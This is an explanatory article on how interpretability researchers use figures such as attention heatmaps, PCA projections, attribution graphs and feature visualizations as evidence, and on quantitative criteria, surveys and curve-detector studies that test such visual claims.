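# Visual Inspection and Quantitative Criteria as Evidence for Interpretability Claims

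## What interpretability figures show and what is claimed from them

Mechanistic interpretability studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. The field now focuses mainly on large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers design the training procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and nobody records what any of them is for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes reverse engineering a network in three steps: breaking it into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing the hypothesis.

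Researchers draw many figures because a model's internal state is a very long list of numbers, and such lists are opaque to a human reader, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They often then use the figure as evidence. A *visual claim* is a statement about a model supported by a pattern that the author asks the reader to see in a figure.

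More now depends on whether such claims are right. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned during 2025 from ambitious reverse engineering to problems of direct practical use. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a similar move by Anthropic's team towards safety work that should be useful within 6 to 18 months, including investigations of why a model misbehaved.

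### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. It first gives each input token a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which reads the vector at a position and adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. An *activation* is the vector that the network computes at one layer and one token position.

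A standard layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position separately, and *attention heads*, which move information between positions. For each position i, a head computes a weight Aᵢⱼ for every position j up to and including i; the weights are positive and sum to one. It also computes a value vector vⱼ from the activation at each position, takes the weighted sum Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ, and adds a transformed version of that sum to the residual stream at i. When Aᵢⱼ is large, researchers say that token i "attends to" token j. Elhage and colleagues stress that the weights, which determine which position the information comes from, are separable from the matrices that determine what the information is.

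A single neuron, which is one unit of an MLP, often responds to several concepts that seem unrelated. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are usually directions in the space of activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the term strictly, requiring that a feature's activation both predict the presence of a concept and have a causal effect on how the model expresses it. Many papers use the word more loosely, for any direction that a particular tool has found.

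The best-known such tool is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a separate network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions. Its encoder turns an activation h into a longer list z, and its decoder D tries to rebuild h from z. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the left-hand term penalises a poor reconstruction, the right-hand term pushes most entries of z to zero, and λ sets the balance between them. Each entry of z measures the strength of one learned direction, and these directions are the SAE's features. Many different sets of directions can do about equally well on this objective, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, so a low loss does not show that the SAE has found the units in which the model computes.

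A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and their connections that a researcher proposes carries out a particular task. The components may be whole attention heads and MLPs or individual features. A circuit rarely explains all of the model's behaviour on the task. Barez and colleagues put the typical share of behavioural variance explained at 60 to 80 per cent.

Two procedures produce many of the figures. The first, *principal component analysis* (PCA), finds the direction along which high-dimensional points vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. Plotting the points along the first two directions gives the flat projection that keeps the most variance. A direction with high variance is not necessarily important to the model, and Barez and colleagues add that the features of interest may overlap, whereas PCA's directions are always perpendicular.

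*Activation patching* replaces an activation from one run of a model with the corresponding activation from another run and measures the effect on the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt with one activation replaced by the saved one, and records how much the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" change. Repeating this for each layer gives a map of where the swap affects the output. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, the map shows which components handle the landmark. It will miss components that do the same thing for both prompts, even if they are essential.

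### Four kinds of figure

An attention heatmap starts from one text and one head. The model computes the weights Aᵢⱼ, and the author draws them as a grid with a row for each token that attends, a column for each token it could attend to, and brighter cells for larger weights. The author picks the text, the head (out of hundreds, in a large model) and the colour scale. There is also a choice of quantity. Heads often rest most of their weight on some default token, such as the first, when nothing in the text matches what they respond to, and the value vector there tends to be small. For that reason Elhage and colleagues multiplied each weight by the length of the value vector, so that brightness stood for how large a vector the head moved. Neither version of the grid contains what the information was, or what later layers did with it. (Authors also draw patching results as heatmaps, usually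 with layers along one side and token positions along the other; there, colour stands for the effect of a swap.)

For a projection of representations, the researcher runs a set of inputs through the model, perhaps the names of the months or a few hundred true and false statements, and collects one activation from each. PCA or a similar method reduces each activation to two or three coordinates, and the researcher plots the points, normally with colours or labels that mark the category of each input. The researcher chooses the inputs, the layer, the token position, the projection method and the components to plot, which need not be the top two. If the plotted components hold 30 per cent of the variance, the plot omits the other 70 per cent, and two groups that overlap in the plot may be well apart in the full space.

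An attribution graph is a diagram that traces estimated influences from the input tokens of a single prompt to one output token. Its nodes are mostly features active on that prompt, and its arrows show estimates of how strongly one feature directly raised or lowered another. Researchers compute these estimates in a more readable stand-in for the model. The full graph can have millions of arrows, so researchers prune it. With the default settings in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), pruning cuts the number of nodes about tenfold, with a 20 per cent drop in the share of behaviour the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes can still remain, and the paper's printed diagrams merge similar features into named boxes. The method holds the attention weights fixed at their values for the prompt, so the graph can show information passing from one token to another but not why the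 attention heads attended where they did.

Researchers usually assign a meaning to a feature by displaying its top-activating examples. They run a large body of text through the model, record how strongly the feature responds at each token, and show the passages with the strongest responses, shading the tokens where the feature responds. A person or another language model then writes a label for what the passages have in common. The body of text, the number of passages, the wording of the label and the restriction to the strongest responses are all choices. The display omits weaker responses, which may follow a different pattern, and passages where the concept appears but the feature stays at zero. It also doesn't show the feature's effect on the model's output.

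### Three claims from one picture

Suppose a paper contains a heatmap of one attention head on the sentence "The old ferry left the harbour before the morning fog had lifted." The half of the grid above the diagonal is blank because a token cannot attend to later tokens. A bright line runs one cell below the diagonal, where each token attends to the one before it ("ferry" to "old", "left" to "ferry", and so on). An author might use this picture to support any of three claims.

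The most modest claim is that *the pattern exists in these data*: on this sentence, the head gives most of its weight to the preceding token. The figure is nearly enough to establish this, because it displays the numbers the claim is about. The reader still needs to check the colour scale. If the brightest colour stands for a weight of 0.3, the line is real but the head does not give most of its weight to the preceding token.

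A larger claim is that *the pattern is general*, so that the head attends to the preceding token whatever the text. One sentence is weak evidence for this, because a head that linked verbs to their subjects and nouns to their modifiers would show high attention in several of the same cells. In this sentence, "left" happens to follow "ferry" and "fog" to follow "morning". Elhage and colleagues gave a similar warning about the attention patterns they had shown on a single well-known paragraph to introduce another type of head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. They then tested those heads on sequences of random tokens, repeated three times, where grammar could not produce the pattern. The same paper also describes a previous-token head, but evidence about other heads in other models makes the general claim about this one only a little more plausible.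 How the author chose the sentence also matters. Barez and colleagues list carefully selected examples, presented without reporting failures or coverage, among the field's persistent evaluation problems.

The largest claim is that the model uses the attention pattern, meaning that the head carries information about each token to the next position and the model's predictions depend on that information. An attention heatmap cannot show this because the weights only record where the head reads from. The vector it passes on might be negligible, or later layers might not use it. Testing the claim requires an intervention, such as patching the head's output and checking whether the predictions change.

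Joshi and colleagues make much the same distinction using a scheme from causal inference. Observations support claims of association, such as that an activation goes along with refusing a request. Interventions support claims about what happens, on the tested prompts, when a researcher changes something. Counterfactual claims, about what the model would have done on one particular input had one thing been different, need still stronger assumptions, and Joshi and colleagues consider them largely unverifiable in current practice. Their clearest example of information that a model may not use comes from *probes*, small classifiers that researchers train to read a property off a model's activations. A probe may recover the property very accurately even though nothing in the model's own computation depends on it. Similarly, colours may separate cleanly in a projection even though the model doesn't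 use the property they represent.

Generality and use are separate claims, and evidence for one does not establish the other. A pattern may recur on every text tested without contributing to the model's behaviour, and a patching experiment may show that a model uses a pattern on forty prompts but not that it does so elsewhere. Heimersheim and Nanda state that patching results hold for the distribution of prompts in the experiment and do not extend to behaviour outside it. Removing a head can also understate its role, because some models contain backup heads that do little until a researcher disables the main head and then take over part of its function. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up about 70 per cent of the lost effect. A small drop after removal is therefore weak evidence that the model was not using the head. A large drop does not show that the head is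 the only mechanism either, since other routes through the network may be able to produce the same behaviour.

Authors do not always specify which claim they are making, and their choice of verb can lead a reader to infer a different one. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. Their method relied on assigning a causal strength to words such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some authors may use out of habit. They attributed the gap to unsettled vocabulary rather than unreliable findings, but this makes little difference to a reader deciding whether to believe a caption.

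A *quantitative criterion* makes a visual claim testable by specifying a statistic, the inputs on which to compute it, a comparison, and a threshold for failure. For the ferry head, a criterion for generality might use the average weight on the preceding token over 1,000 passages that the author did not select, compared with the same average for every other head in the model. The claim would fail if the ferry head's average were below 0.5 or if any other head had a higher average. The numbers are arbitrary, but the author has to commit to them before seeing the result.

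The measurement can then have one of three outcomes. If the average is 0.8 and no other head is close, the claim of generality *held up*. If it is 0.8 on English prose but 0.2 on computer code, the claim *narrowed*, because the measurement supports only a weaker version of it. If it is 0.1, the claim *failed*, even though the bright line in the original figure was real. None of these results would show whether the model uses the head, which needs a separate criterion that includes an intervention.

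## How often interpretability papers rely on figures and chosen examples

Complaints about hand-picked evidence are common in this literature. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) list potential pitfalls in the field, including showing results only on favourable examples and omitting checks against random models. Barez and colleagues add that many new methods lack an adequate comparison with simple baselines. Neither paper gives a count, and no study published by early December 2026 appears to have measured what share of mechanistic claims depend on a figure judged by eye. Existing counts measure related things, and most come from the wider field of explainable AI (XAI), which covers any method for making a model's behaviour understandable to people.

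### Counts from explainable AI

The most relevant count is several years old and covers papers from 2014 to 2020. For *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), Nauta, Trienes and colleagues searched the titles of papers from twelve large computer-science conferences for words such as "explain" and "interpret". They found 312 papers that introduced a method for explaining a model, read the main text of each, and recorded how it evaluated the explanations. In 33 per cent of the papers, the only evidence was anecdotal, meaning individual examples that looked reasonable. Some quantitative evaluation appeared in 58 per cent and a study with human participants in 22 per cent, with some papers containing both. The share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell over the period.

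A quantitative evaluation in this sense could still be weak. Nauta and colleagues distinguished twelve properties that an explanation might have, and 73 of the roughly 180 papers with a quantitative evaluation measured only one of them. Often that property was coherence, which is agreement with what people already believe about the subject. A numerical coherence score for a heatmap still measures only whether the heatmap looks right to people.

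These figures don't transfer to mechanistic interpretability. Most of the papers predate the current methods, and the reviewers asked whether authors had evaluated a *method* for producing explanations. They excluded measurements in which authors used explanations to learn about a model, and much mechanistic work is of that kind.

A more recent survey, in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), covers more mechanistic papers but addresses a different question. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered 20 yes-or-no questions about 617 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine-learning conferences. The paper gives the years as 2023–2024, though its breakdown by conference includes ICLR 2025. The researchers found candidates by searching abstracts for keywords, and the model then judged whether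 each paper was mainly about explainability.

According to the model's answers, 56 per cent of the papers claimed to have tested *faithfulness*, which here means that an explanation reflects what the model being explained really does. (In work on circuits, it means more narrowly how much of a model's behaviour remains when only the proposed circuit is left to produce it.) The share ranged from 49 per cent at NeurIPS 2023 to 63 per cent at ICLR 2024. Only 11 per cent of all the papers claimed to include a user study.

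The other 44 per cent did not necessarily rely on pictures, since they may have measured something other than faithfulness. Some of the 56 per cent may have offered a figure as their test, because the model recorded what authors claimed and not how good the test was. The checklist that Moshkovitz and colleagues propose for future papers warns against treating a visualisation as validation, but none of their 20 questions measures how often that happens. Only 19 per cent of the papers were mainly about mechanistic interpretability, and the survey has no separate faithfulness result for them.

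The model's accuracy is also uncertain. Moshkovitz and colleagues answered 25 randomly chosen paper-and-question pairs by hand and agreed with the model on 22 of them (88 per cent). With so few checks, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 70 to 96 per cent. If the model was wrong 12 per cent of the time on every question, in both directions, the headline figure of 56 per cent would correspond to a true share of about 58 per cent, but the 11 per cent for user studies could consist entirely of errors. The real error rate for user studies is probably lower, because a user study is easy to recognise, but 25 checks spread over 20 questions are too few to confirm this.

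Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed researchers and practitioners about a recent project, and reported results for the 34 who had used methods for explaining models after training. Respondents could choose several answers about how they had checked that their explanations were correct. Twelve had used a quantitative metric, 15 had compared the explanations with expert knowledge, and eight had not evaluated correctness. Of these eight, three were unsure whether the explanations were right, and five assumed they were because they matched expectations. Those five come closest in these surveys to accepting an explanation because it looked right. But only four of the 34 respondents had used mechanistic methods, and people who volunteer for a survey about explainability may not be typical of those who use it.

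Estimates of how many papers include a user study depend heavily on the choice of denominator. Nauta and colleagues found user studies in 22 per cent of papers and Moshkovitz and colleagues in 11 per cent, but Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found them in only 0.7 per cent. They searched a large bibliographic database and found 18,254 XAI papers, of which 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" in the title or abstract. They read only those 253, judged 237 to be on topic, and found a human study in 128, which is 0.7 per cent of all the papers but 54 per cent of the on-topic papers they read. The lower figure should be treated as a minimum, because it leaves out any user study reported in a paper without one of those phrases in its title or abstract. The share of papers that "rely on figures" would likewise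 depend on whether the denominator is all interpretability papers, all mechanistic papers, or only those whose authors cite a figure as evidence.

### Audits of mechanistic papers

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined ten mechanistic papers, including several of the best known. They chose the papers to cover circuits, sparse autoencoders, probing, and causal abstraction, which tests whether a simple causal model matches a network's internals. A single coder judged what kind of claim each abstract made, whether the authors stated the assumptions behind it, whether they included a test that could have shown the claim to be false, and whether they offered a validation score in place of the assumptions that a causal claim needs.

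None of the ten papers had a falsifiability test by this coding. Three had a partial substitute, such as an analysis of how the result changes under different conditions, and seven had none. The same audit suggests that the papers did not rely mainly on figures, because they contained plenty of measurement. In eight of the ten, the coder found that authors had used a validation score, at least partly, where they should have stated their assumptions. Lin and Liu object to what the authors took their measurements to establish.

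For a second audit, two people independently coded 30 papers, working only from the title, abstract, research area, venue and year. Lin and Liu report how often the two agreed:

| What the coders judged | Raw agreement | Cohen's κ | Krippendorff's α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of claim in the abstract | 80% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Disclosure of assumptions | 57% | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Falsifiability | 77% | 0.52 | 0.51 |
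| Validation score in place of assumptions | 77% | 0.43 | 0.40 |

Raw agreement flatters coders, because two people who assign labels at random will sometimes match. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each coder used each label. A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement; α is a similar measure. For falsifiability, the published figures imply an expected chance agreement of about 52 per cent, so the observed 77 per cent is a moderate result. For disclosure of assumptions, the coders agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance, largely because they disagreed about whether an informal remark on limitations counted.

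Lin and Liu found a validation score in place of assumptions in 19 of the 30 papers when they resolved the disagreements strictly, and in 26 when they resolved them permissively. Under either rule, no paper had a section dedicated to its assumptions. Even this is weak evidence about the papers themselves, because the coders were reading abstracts.

Neither sample shows how common these faults are in the field, and Lin and Liu don't claim that it does. They chose the ten papers in the first sample for coverage. Even if they had drawn them at random, finding no falsifiability test in ten papers would be compatible with up to about a quarter of all papers having one. The 30-paper audit is larger, but its coders couldn't see tests that appeared only in the body of a paper, and its main result ranges from 63 to 87 per cent depending on the rule for settling disagreements.

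The pilot study by Joshi and colleagues counted claims instead of papers, which makes it more useful in one respect. Of its 186 claims, 36 (19 per cent) rested on purely observational methods, such as probing and looking at attention patterns, and 150 on methods that intervene in the model. This split does not show how many claims were judged by eye. Some of the 36 had quantitative support, because a probe's accuracy is a number, while a patching heatmap judged only by eye would fall among the 150. Joshi and colleagues also chose their 50 papers to span the main types of method, so the proportions partly reflect that choice.

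### How to count claims that rest on a figure

A direct count would have to count individual claims, along with the evidence researchers cite for each. Counting papers would be too coarse, since researchers may test a paper's main result on thousands of prompts and support a secondary one with a single heatmap. Counting figures wouldn't work either, because one figure can support claims of very different strength, as the heatmap of the ferry sentence did.

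The researchers would first fix a list of eligible papers and draw from it at random. The list could be every paper accepted at the three big conferences over two years whose abstract concerns the internals of a neural network. Some influential mechanistic work appears only on company websites and forums, so they would need to sample it separately.

For the coding rule, the coder could imagine the figure gone and ask whether the remaining text, tables and appendices contain a statistic that could have come out against the claim. There would be four possible labels:

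- *Measured*: there is such a statistic, with something to compare it to, such as the same average for other heads.
- *Number only*: there is a statistic but no comparison.
- *Figure only*: nothing is left except the author's description of the pattern.
- *Direct display*: the claim is only about the values drawn in the figure, as when an author says that a head attends to the preceding token on this one sentence.

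The last label keeps modest descriptions separate from unsupported generalisations in the count. The coder would also record whether the authors chose their examples at random, by a stated rule, or in some way they don't explain.

Some cases need to be decided in advance. A colour scale shouldn't count as a statistic. A statistic should count only if it bears on the claim, so a score for a whole circuit would not support a claim about what one of its heads does. A missing significance test should probably be marked separately, because it is a different fault and may be widespread. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, found that it was the most common consistency failure in 30 mechanistic research outputs, 20 of them produced by AI agents.

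Two coders would read each paper in full without seeing each other's labels. For at least some papers, they should also extract the claims separately. In Joshi and colleagues' consistency check, seven language models labelled the same list of claims, so the check measured how far they agreed on labels but not whether they would have found the same claims. It would help to try the rules on perhaps 20 papers, revise the rules, and leave those papers out of the final count. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), a review of how researchers use projection methods such as PCA, also worked in stages, moving from a bibliometric analysis to a loose reading and then a structured one. The published result should include κ for each label and the counts when disagreements are resolved strictly and when they are resolved permissively.

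A language model could do much of the first pass, but its answers would need more checking than in the existing surveys. If it agreed with human coders about 90 per cent of the time, estimating that rate to within five percentage points would take about 140 hand-checked answers to the figure-only question.

A sample of 400 claims from about 110 papers would give the share to within six or seven percentage points, if claims about figures in the same paper resemble one another as much as the claims Joshi and colleagues studied. Because of this resemblance, an additional claim from the same paper tends to add less information than one from a new paper. Joshi and colleagues allowed for this and gave a 95 per cent interval of about 44 to 63 per cent for their main result, roughly a third wider than if the claims had been independent. At two hours a paper, each coder would need five or six weeks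 of full-time reading.

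## When a pattern seen by eye counts as evidence

A claim that rests only on a figure may still be true, and some patterns are so clear that a statistic would add little. Olah and Jermyn defend this kind of evidence in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, a 2024 note from Anthropic's interpretability team. They don't object to measurement, but they argue that in a field as young as interpretability, a close look at examples is often a better guide than a number.

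### Why a number can mislead

An experiment that ends in one number works well when researchers already know the competing explanations. Physicists can design a gravitational-wave measurement for which general relativity and a specific rival theory predict different results. A nineteenth-century physicist who asked what powers the Sun could not have found the answer by testing the known explanations against each other, because nobody had thought of nuclear physics yet. Olah and Jermyn think interpretability researchers are in much the same position, since they still disagree about whether it makes sense to think of a model in terms of features at all.

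A single number also discards most of the data. Olah and Jermyn's example is Anscombe's quartet, four sets of eleven points that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973. In every set the x values average 9, the y values average 7.5, the correlation is 0.82 and the best-fitting line is y = 3 + 0.5x. Plotting the sets reveals four different relationships that the correlation alone can't distinguish. One set is a loose cloud around that line, and another is a smooth arch. A third has ten points exactly on a different line and one point far off it. In the last, ten points share an x value and a single distant point determines the slope.

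Careful measurement doesn't help if the quantity is the wrong one, as Olah and Jermyn's own team found with sparse autoencoders. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) for February describe an attempt to fix a side effect of the standard training objective. The λ‖z‖₁ term pushes every activation towards zero, including strong ones that ought to stay strong, so features come out weaker than they should. The team replaced it with a penalty on each activation z of

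(A/B) tanh(Bz)

For small z this is close to Az, so it pushes weak activations towards zero as the standard term does. For large z it levels off at A/B and stops pushing.

The team judged the new SAEs by how few features were active at once and by how much of the language model's performance survived when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activations. The new SAEs offered a better trade-off between the two, often by a wide margin. But when the researchers looked at the features, they found them much harder to interpret. They traced the problem to features that fired very often, the most active of them on more than 10 per cent of tokens. They could not have detected this from the average number of active features. If an SAE has 10,000 features and 20 are active on an average token, every feature might fire on 0.2 per cent of tokens, or 200 of them might fire on 10 per cent and the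 rest never.

This supports the warning about metrics, but the team used both inspection and measurement. Inspection exposed the problem, and a different metric, the frequency of each feature, located it. "Harder to interpret" was also the team's own judgement, with no score or blind comparison behind it. By August, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) included a note on how to evaluate the interpretability of such features. Despite this problem, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) for January list a tanh penalty in the team's current recipe, alongside a different activation function and an extra term that keeps features from becoming permanently inactive.

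### The signal of structure

Olah and Jermyn propose a way to tell a real pattern from an accident, which they call the *signal of structure*. This is structure in the observations that cannot be an artefact of measurement or have come from some other source, so it must reflect something in the object under study, even if nobody yet understands it. They compare it to a significance test without a hypothesis fixed in advance. The observer sees an intricate pattern that nobody predicted and rejects noise as the explanation because noise would essentially never produce it.

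Their note gives the principle without a procedure. One way to apply it is to list every place the pattern could have come from and try to rule each one out:

| Possible source | How it could produce the pattern | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Random variation happens to look regular | Repeat the analysis on new data |
| Input | The text or image already contains the pattern | Keep the input and change the network |
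| Method | The projection, optimiser or colour scale draws such patterns from almost anything | Run the method on data that lack the claimed property |
| Architecture | Any network with this layout would show it, trained or not | Run the analysis on an untrained network |
| Selection | The author inspected many cases and showed the best | Draw cases at random and report how many the author inspected |

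Olah and Jermyn's main example is the cells that Robert Hooke drew from his microscope in the 1660s. The rows of small walled compartments he saw are far too regular to be noise. A lens can blur an image or add a flare, but neither looks like compartments, and a flaw in the lens would stay in place when the observer moved the specimen. The pattern can't come from a separate input, because the specimen is itself the object of study. Olah and Jermyn also say that the observation would stand even if Hooke had selected this specimen after looking at hundreds of dull ones he never mentioned.

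That last point holds only because the pattern is so unlikely to arise by chance. Selection matters a great deal for weaker patterns. If noise produces a pattern in one neuron out of 1,000 on average, a researcher who inspects 1,000 neurons has a 63 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

Some saliency maps look detailed only because the input image is detailed. A saliency map is a heatmap over an image that marks the pixels with the most influence on a classifier's output. It may trace the outline of a dog precisely, but that outline was already in the photograph. Olah and Jermyn argue that a map's intricacy is no reason to think it shows something about the network, though it still might, and that the author needs another argument or an experiment. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, give some support for this suspicion by citing tests in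 which many methods produced nearly the same map after researchers had randomised the network's weights. Attention heatmaps have the same problem, as in the ferry example.

### What the test leaves open

Leavitt and Morcos are much more wary of visual evidence. They argue that a striking graphic can give a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it represents the model accurately. Visual inspection also lets researchers pick the examples that fit, perhaps without meaning to, and read their expectations into ambiguous ones. They recommend stating hypotheses that an experiment could refute.

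They show what this involves with a series of hypotheses about neurons that respond selectively to one kind of thing. The claim that such neurons are the "foundation" of how a network functions can't be tested, because "foundation" has no definite meaning here. The prediction that selective neurons exist can be tested, but confirming it would be weak evidence that they matter, since they might exist and do nothing important. It is better to predict that deleting them will lower accuracy. It is better still to predict that deleting neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to their selectivity, and to test this against a stated rival hypothesis, such as that the network relies on directions spread across many neurons. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) puts causal and mechanistic work in the middle of this scale, with hypotheses that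 range from weakly to moderately falsifiable.

In practice, a pattern can exist in a network without mattering to its performance. In earlier experiments, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on neurons that responded selectively to particular classes of image. The networks worked largely without such neurons, and some performed better.

Selected examples raise a related problem. A network has thousands of neurons and far more ways to group them, so a researcher who looks for neurons that seem to connect sensibly will find some and can tell a plausible story about each. If a paper presents only such examples, the reader can't tell how many candidates the researcher passed over. A story can also be plausible without helping anyone predict or change what the network does.

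Most of this is compatible with Olah and Jermyn's view. A pattern that passes their test shows that something is there, but not what it means, and they say much the same about their own example of the weights between curve-detecting neurons in an image classifier. As with the ferry heatmap, the signal of structure can establish that a pattern exists, but not its generality or use. The disagreement is over how much it matters that a pattern exists, which depends on the reader's purpose. Unexpected structure may be the most valuable thing a researcher can find when choosing what to study next, but someone deciding whether a model is safe to release can do little with it until further tests show what it does.

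The test also has no established threshold for how intricate a pattern must be to rule out noise, and few interpretability figures are as striking as Hooke's cells. When two readers disagree, the next step is to run the same analysis on a *null model*, which is data or a network that lacks the claimed property, to see what the figure looks like without that property.

### Curve detectors

Pictures of what a neuron in an image classifier responds to make a good test case, because researchers have both relied on them heavily and measured them. The technique, *feature visualization*, starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels in whatever direction most increases the neuron's activation. In a common form it searches for the image

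x* = argmax [a(x) − R(x)]

where a(x) is the neuron's activation on image x and R(x) penalises images that look unnatural. Without some such constraint the results tend to look like noise, so part of what a viewer sees comes from the designer's choice of R.

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) applied feature visualization to ten neurons in one layer of InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. The synthetic images all showed curves, with a different orientation for each neuron. The paper then divided "these neurons detect curves" into four claims: the neurons respond to curves themselves rather than to something that tends to accompany curves, they do so across sizes, colours and textures, they have no important second function, and together they cover every orientation.

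For one of the neurons, an author sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated it. Images that activated it strongly were reliably curves. But the neuron fired weakly far more often than strongly, and many of the images in the weak range had no curve that the author could see. When the researchers weighted images by how much they contributed to the neuron's average activation, curves and imperfect curves made up 55 per cent. They considered this consistent with a curve detector and attributed the remainder to labelling errors and noise. The remaining 45 per cent could equally be counted as unexplained, and without a threshold fixed in advance, the figure can't show which interpretation is right. The researchers did find faint curves in many of the supposedly curveless images, but they used another form of feature visualization to do so, so the check wasn't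 independent of the method.

Their experiments with artificial drawings are more convincing, because a drawn curve has no background for the neuron to respond to instead. They varied the orientation and radius of the curves and recorded the response to each. The best drawings raised the neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. Colour and brightness made little difference, and the sharper a corner was, the weaker the response. These results support the claims about cause and generality. They also show that barely visible changes to a drawing could move the response by several standard deviations, which the pictures had not revealed.

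The claim about orientations narrowed. The responses of the ten neurons, plotted together, left two wide gaps, which Cammarata and colleagues attributed partly to other neurons that respond to curves in two directions. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, later trained SAEs on the same network and, checking with the same artificial curves, found features that filled several gaps. One of the two-direction neurons split mainly into two single-curve features and a weaker two-direction feature, which shrank as Gorton increased the pressure for sparsity. Gorton presents these results as examples, not a systematic survey.

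*Curve Circuits* (2021), by Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, reports the hardest test. They worked out from the network's weights how it builds its curve neurons, then built artificial ones by hand on the same principles. The handmade neurons responded much as the originals did to drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations. A seriously mistaken account of the mechanism would probably have failed this test. The team had expected to understand the curve neurons in a week, but spent months on them.

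### Predicting a neuron's responses from its picture

For most neurons, a viewer has only the pictures, so it matters whether they convey how the neuron behaves. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this on units in InceptionV1. A unit here is a set of neurons that apply the same filter at every position in the image. Participants studied synthetic images, some made to activate a unit as strongly as possible and others as weakly as possible. They then saw two photographs, one from each extreme of the unit's range, and had to choose the one that activated it strongly. As a baseline, the researchers repeated the task with photographs in place of the synthetic images. The first experiment had 10 participants and the second had 23. Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the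 time.

| Reference images | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, first experiment | 82% ± 4 | 92% ± 2 |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, second experiment | 72% ± 4 | 91% ± 3 |
| One strongest only, second experiment | 64% ± 5 | 73% ± 4 |

The synthetic images did give people information about a unit, as claimed, but less than ordinary photographs, which are simpler to produce. People with experience of such networks did no better than others. Units that researchers had picked for their clear pictures were only slightly easier to interpret than units chosen at random, and the difference was not statistically significant. That counts somewhat against the suspicion that published examples make the method look better than it is, although an experiment with ten people could have missed a moderate effect.

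Photographs may have had an advantage, since the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that responses to natural images are what people usually want explained. That is reasonable if the goal is prediction, but a person can predict a neuron's response without knowing what causes it. For example, many of the photographs that most strongly activate the curve neuron studied by Cammarata and colleagues show clocks. A participant who took it for a clock detector would often choose correctly, because the test photographs would also include clocks.

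Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the task on a much larger scale, with 767 units from nine models and more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed every quality check. Photographs again worked better than synthetic images as references, and participants scored about 80 per cent with them whatever the model. For two of the models, the researchers made the test slightly harder by taking the test photographs from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, and the corresponding point at the low end, instead of the very extremes. Scores with reference photographs fell sharply, and scores with synthetic images fell almost to chance. People had learned about a unit's most extreme responses from the reference images, but little about the rest of its behaviour.

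These scores needed a control as well. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, suspected that participants were using the weakly activating images to rule out the wrong answer. They replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of each unit's range, which should have given participants almost no information about the unit. Participants still chose correctly 60.0 per cent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32. Zimmermann and colleagues had scored ResNet-50 as the more interpretable model, at 83 per cent against 80. The order reverses when the scores are measured from these baselines, because ViT-B/32 is 27 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 is only 23 above. Borowski and colleagues' main comparison is less open to this problem, because participants still did better with photographs when they saw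 a single strongly activating image and had no weakly activating images to help them eliminate an answer.

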